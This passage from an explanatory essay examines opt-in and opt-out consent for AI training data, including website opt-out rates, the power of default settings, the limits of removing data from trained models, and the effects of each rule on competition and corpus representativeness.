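The best measurements concern websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* describes a crawl of 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of listed sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which omits sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, such lists missed about a third of the opt-outs.

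Most site owners kept their provider's default setting. The opt-out stayed on at 60% to 95% of a web shop platform's or hosting company's sites when the company switched it on by default, but at most 2.1% of owners switched it on when they had to do so themselves. Default settings accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list. The comparison is not a true experiment, because different platforms attract different customers, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

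No company appears to have published the share of its users who accept or refuse AI training when asked directly. Taylor Wessing expected the same pattern among Meta's users, with many never opting in and most never opting out. As a rough illustration, suppose that only the 7% who told noyb's pollsters they wanted the training would opt in, and that 4% would opt out. Meta could then use the posts of 7% of its users under an opt-in rule and 96% under an opt-out rule, even though users held the same opinions in both cases.

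Whoever sets the default largely decides how much data developers get. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default.

### Withdrawing data after training

People who agreed to training, or failed to refuse in time, may later change their minds. When Meta began training on Europeans' posts, objections made after 26 May 2025 protected only new posts, according to *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, an advice page from the German university RPTU.

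Such deadlines have a technical reason. Each step of training builds on the ones before it, so the model has no separate entry for the gardener's post that a developer could delete. The surest remedy is to retrain without the post, either from the beginning or from a copy of the model saved before the post was used in training. Retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so few developers would do it for one person. It is easier to leave the post out of the next model.

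Methods that need less computation change the finished model. A developer can train it a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while using other text to preserve its general abilities. This can stop the model from reproducing a passage when someone asks for it in the usual way, but researchers have often recovered supposedly removed material by asking differently or by briefly training the model on something related. A filter that blocks certain answers is simpler still, but it leaves the model unchanged and has no effect on copies that people run without it.

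Removal is also incomplete when other websites have copied the text. Fan and colleagues counted documents that shared a 50-word passage with *The New York Times*. Removing the sites that barred AI crawlers, including the newspaper's own, reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

These limits matter most when a model has memorised something about a person, and they are a reason to put more effort into prevention than removal. Goldfish loss, a method Fan and colleagues mention, skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so the model never learns the exact passage. Developers can also check for new opt-outs before each training run. *Apertus* (2025) describes how developers applied websites' current opt-outs to copies of their pages from as far back as 2013 for the first Apertus models.

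Withdrawal is easier with a recommender like Pinterest's. Deleting a user's history would stop it from shaping her recommendations, though a faint influence on the model would remain.

### Large platforms and small developers

An opt-in rule could favour firms that already have many users. noyb says Meta has at least 274 million users in the European Union. If 7% of them opted in, Meta could still train on the posts of about 19 million people, while a new company would have no users to ask. A firm that people depend on can also press them to agree. One commenter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* complained that an e-mail feature was available only to people who let the provider train on all their messages.

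This is a good reason to forbid such pressure, but a weaker reason to prefer opt-out, because under an opt-out rule Meta would keep nearly everyone's posts and have a larger advantage in private data. The free-posts rule helps newcomers more, at least where platforms let them scrape public posts. Shared collections such as the Common Pile, which anyone can use, help them too. Loakman and Lin raise a different concern, that companies required to get permission could fall behind rivals in countries with looser copyright laws. They also speculate that authors would give permission more readily for models that everyone can use for free.

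Opt-outs can also distort competition. Website operators often overlook the crawlers of lesser-known developers, so a company could gain data just by attracting little attention.

### Whose language models learn

People who agree to training may differ from those who refuse, so an opt-in corpus might represent some groups poorly. Meta made a version of this argument in Europe in June 2024, when it claimed that models would serve Europeans badly if they did not learn from Europeans' public posts (ABC News, *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*).

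Opt-in data should be compared with existing corpora, which are not representative either. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text in Common Crawl. An opt-in campaign could worsen this imbalance if mainly technology enthusiasts agreed. It could also make the data more representative if a developer sought out older people or speakers of small languages, although that would take money and patience.

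Opt-outs also change the mix of training data. In Fan and colleagues' corpus, removing sites that refused AI crawlers reduced the share of news and science and increased that of personal blogs. Longpre and colleagues expected a shift from news, forums and social media towards the websites of shops and organisations. Honouring opt-outs removed a larger share of the Apertus developers' English text than of their text in other languages. Their newest large model still averaged 52.3% on multilingual tests, close to Qwen3.5's 53.6%, so honouring opt-outs need not make a model much weaker in smaller languages.

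The stronger objection to opt-out is that it burdens people who never hear of it. noyb criticised European regulators for urging people to opt out of Meta's training, saying this put the responsibility on users instead of the company. Those who do hear of it may have to opt out repeatedly. Another commenter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* found that their privacy settings changed back after every major update.

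The burden of opting out also falls unevenly. Large publishers, which restrict AI crawlers far more often than most websites, have staff who follow these matters, unlike a retired plant scientist with a gardening website. A fairer opt-out would need direct notice, one request that covered many developers, and a refusal that stayed in force. Even that might not help Denise, who may not know that the forum page exists. Of the four rules, only the risk rule would protect her without anyone first having to recognise who the sentence was for or about, if the developer's filter detected the word "hospital".
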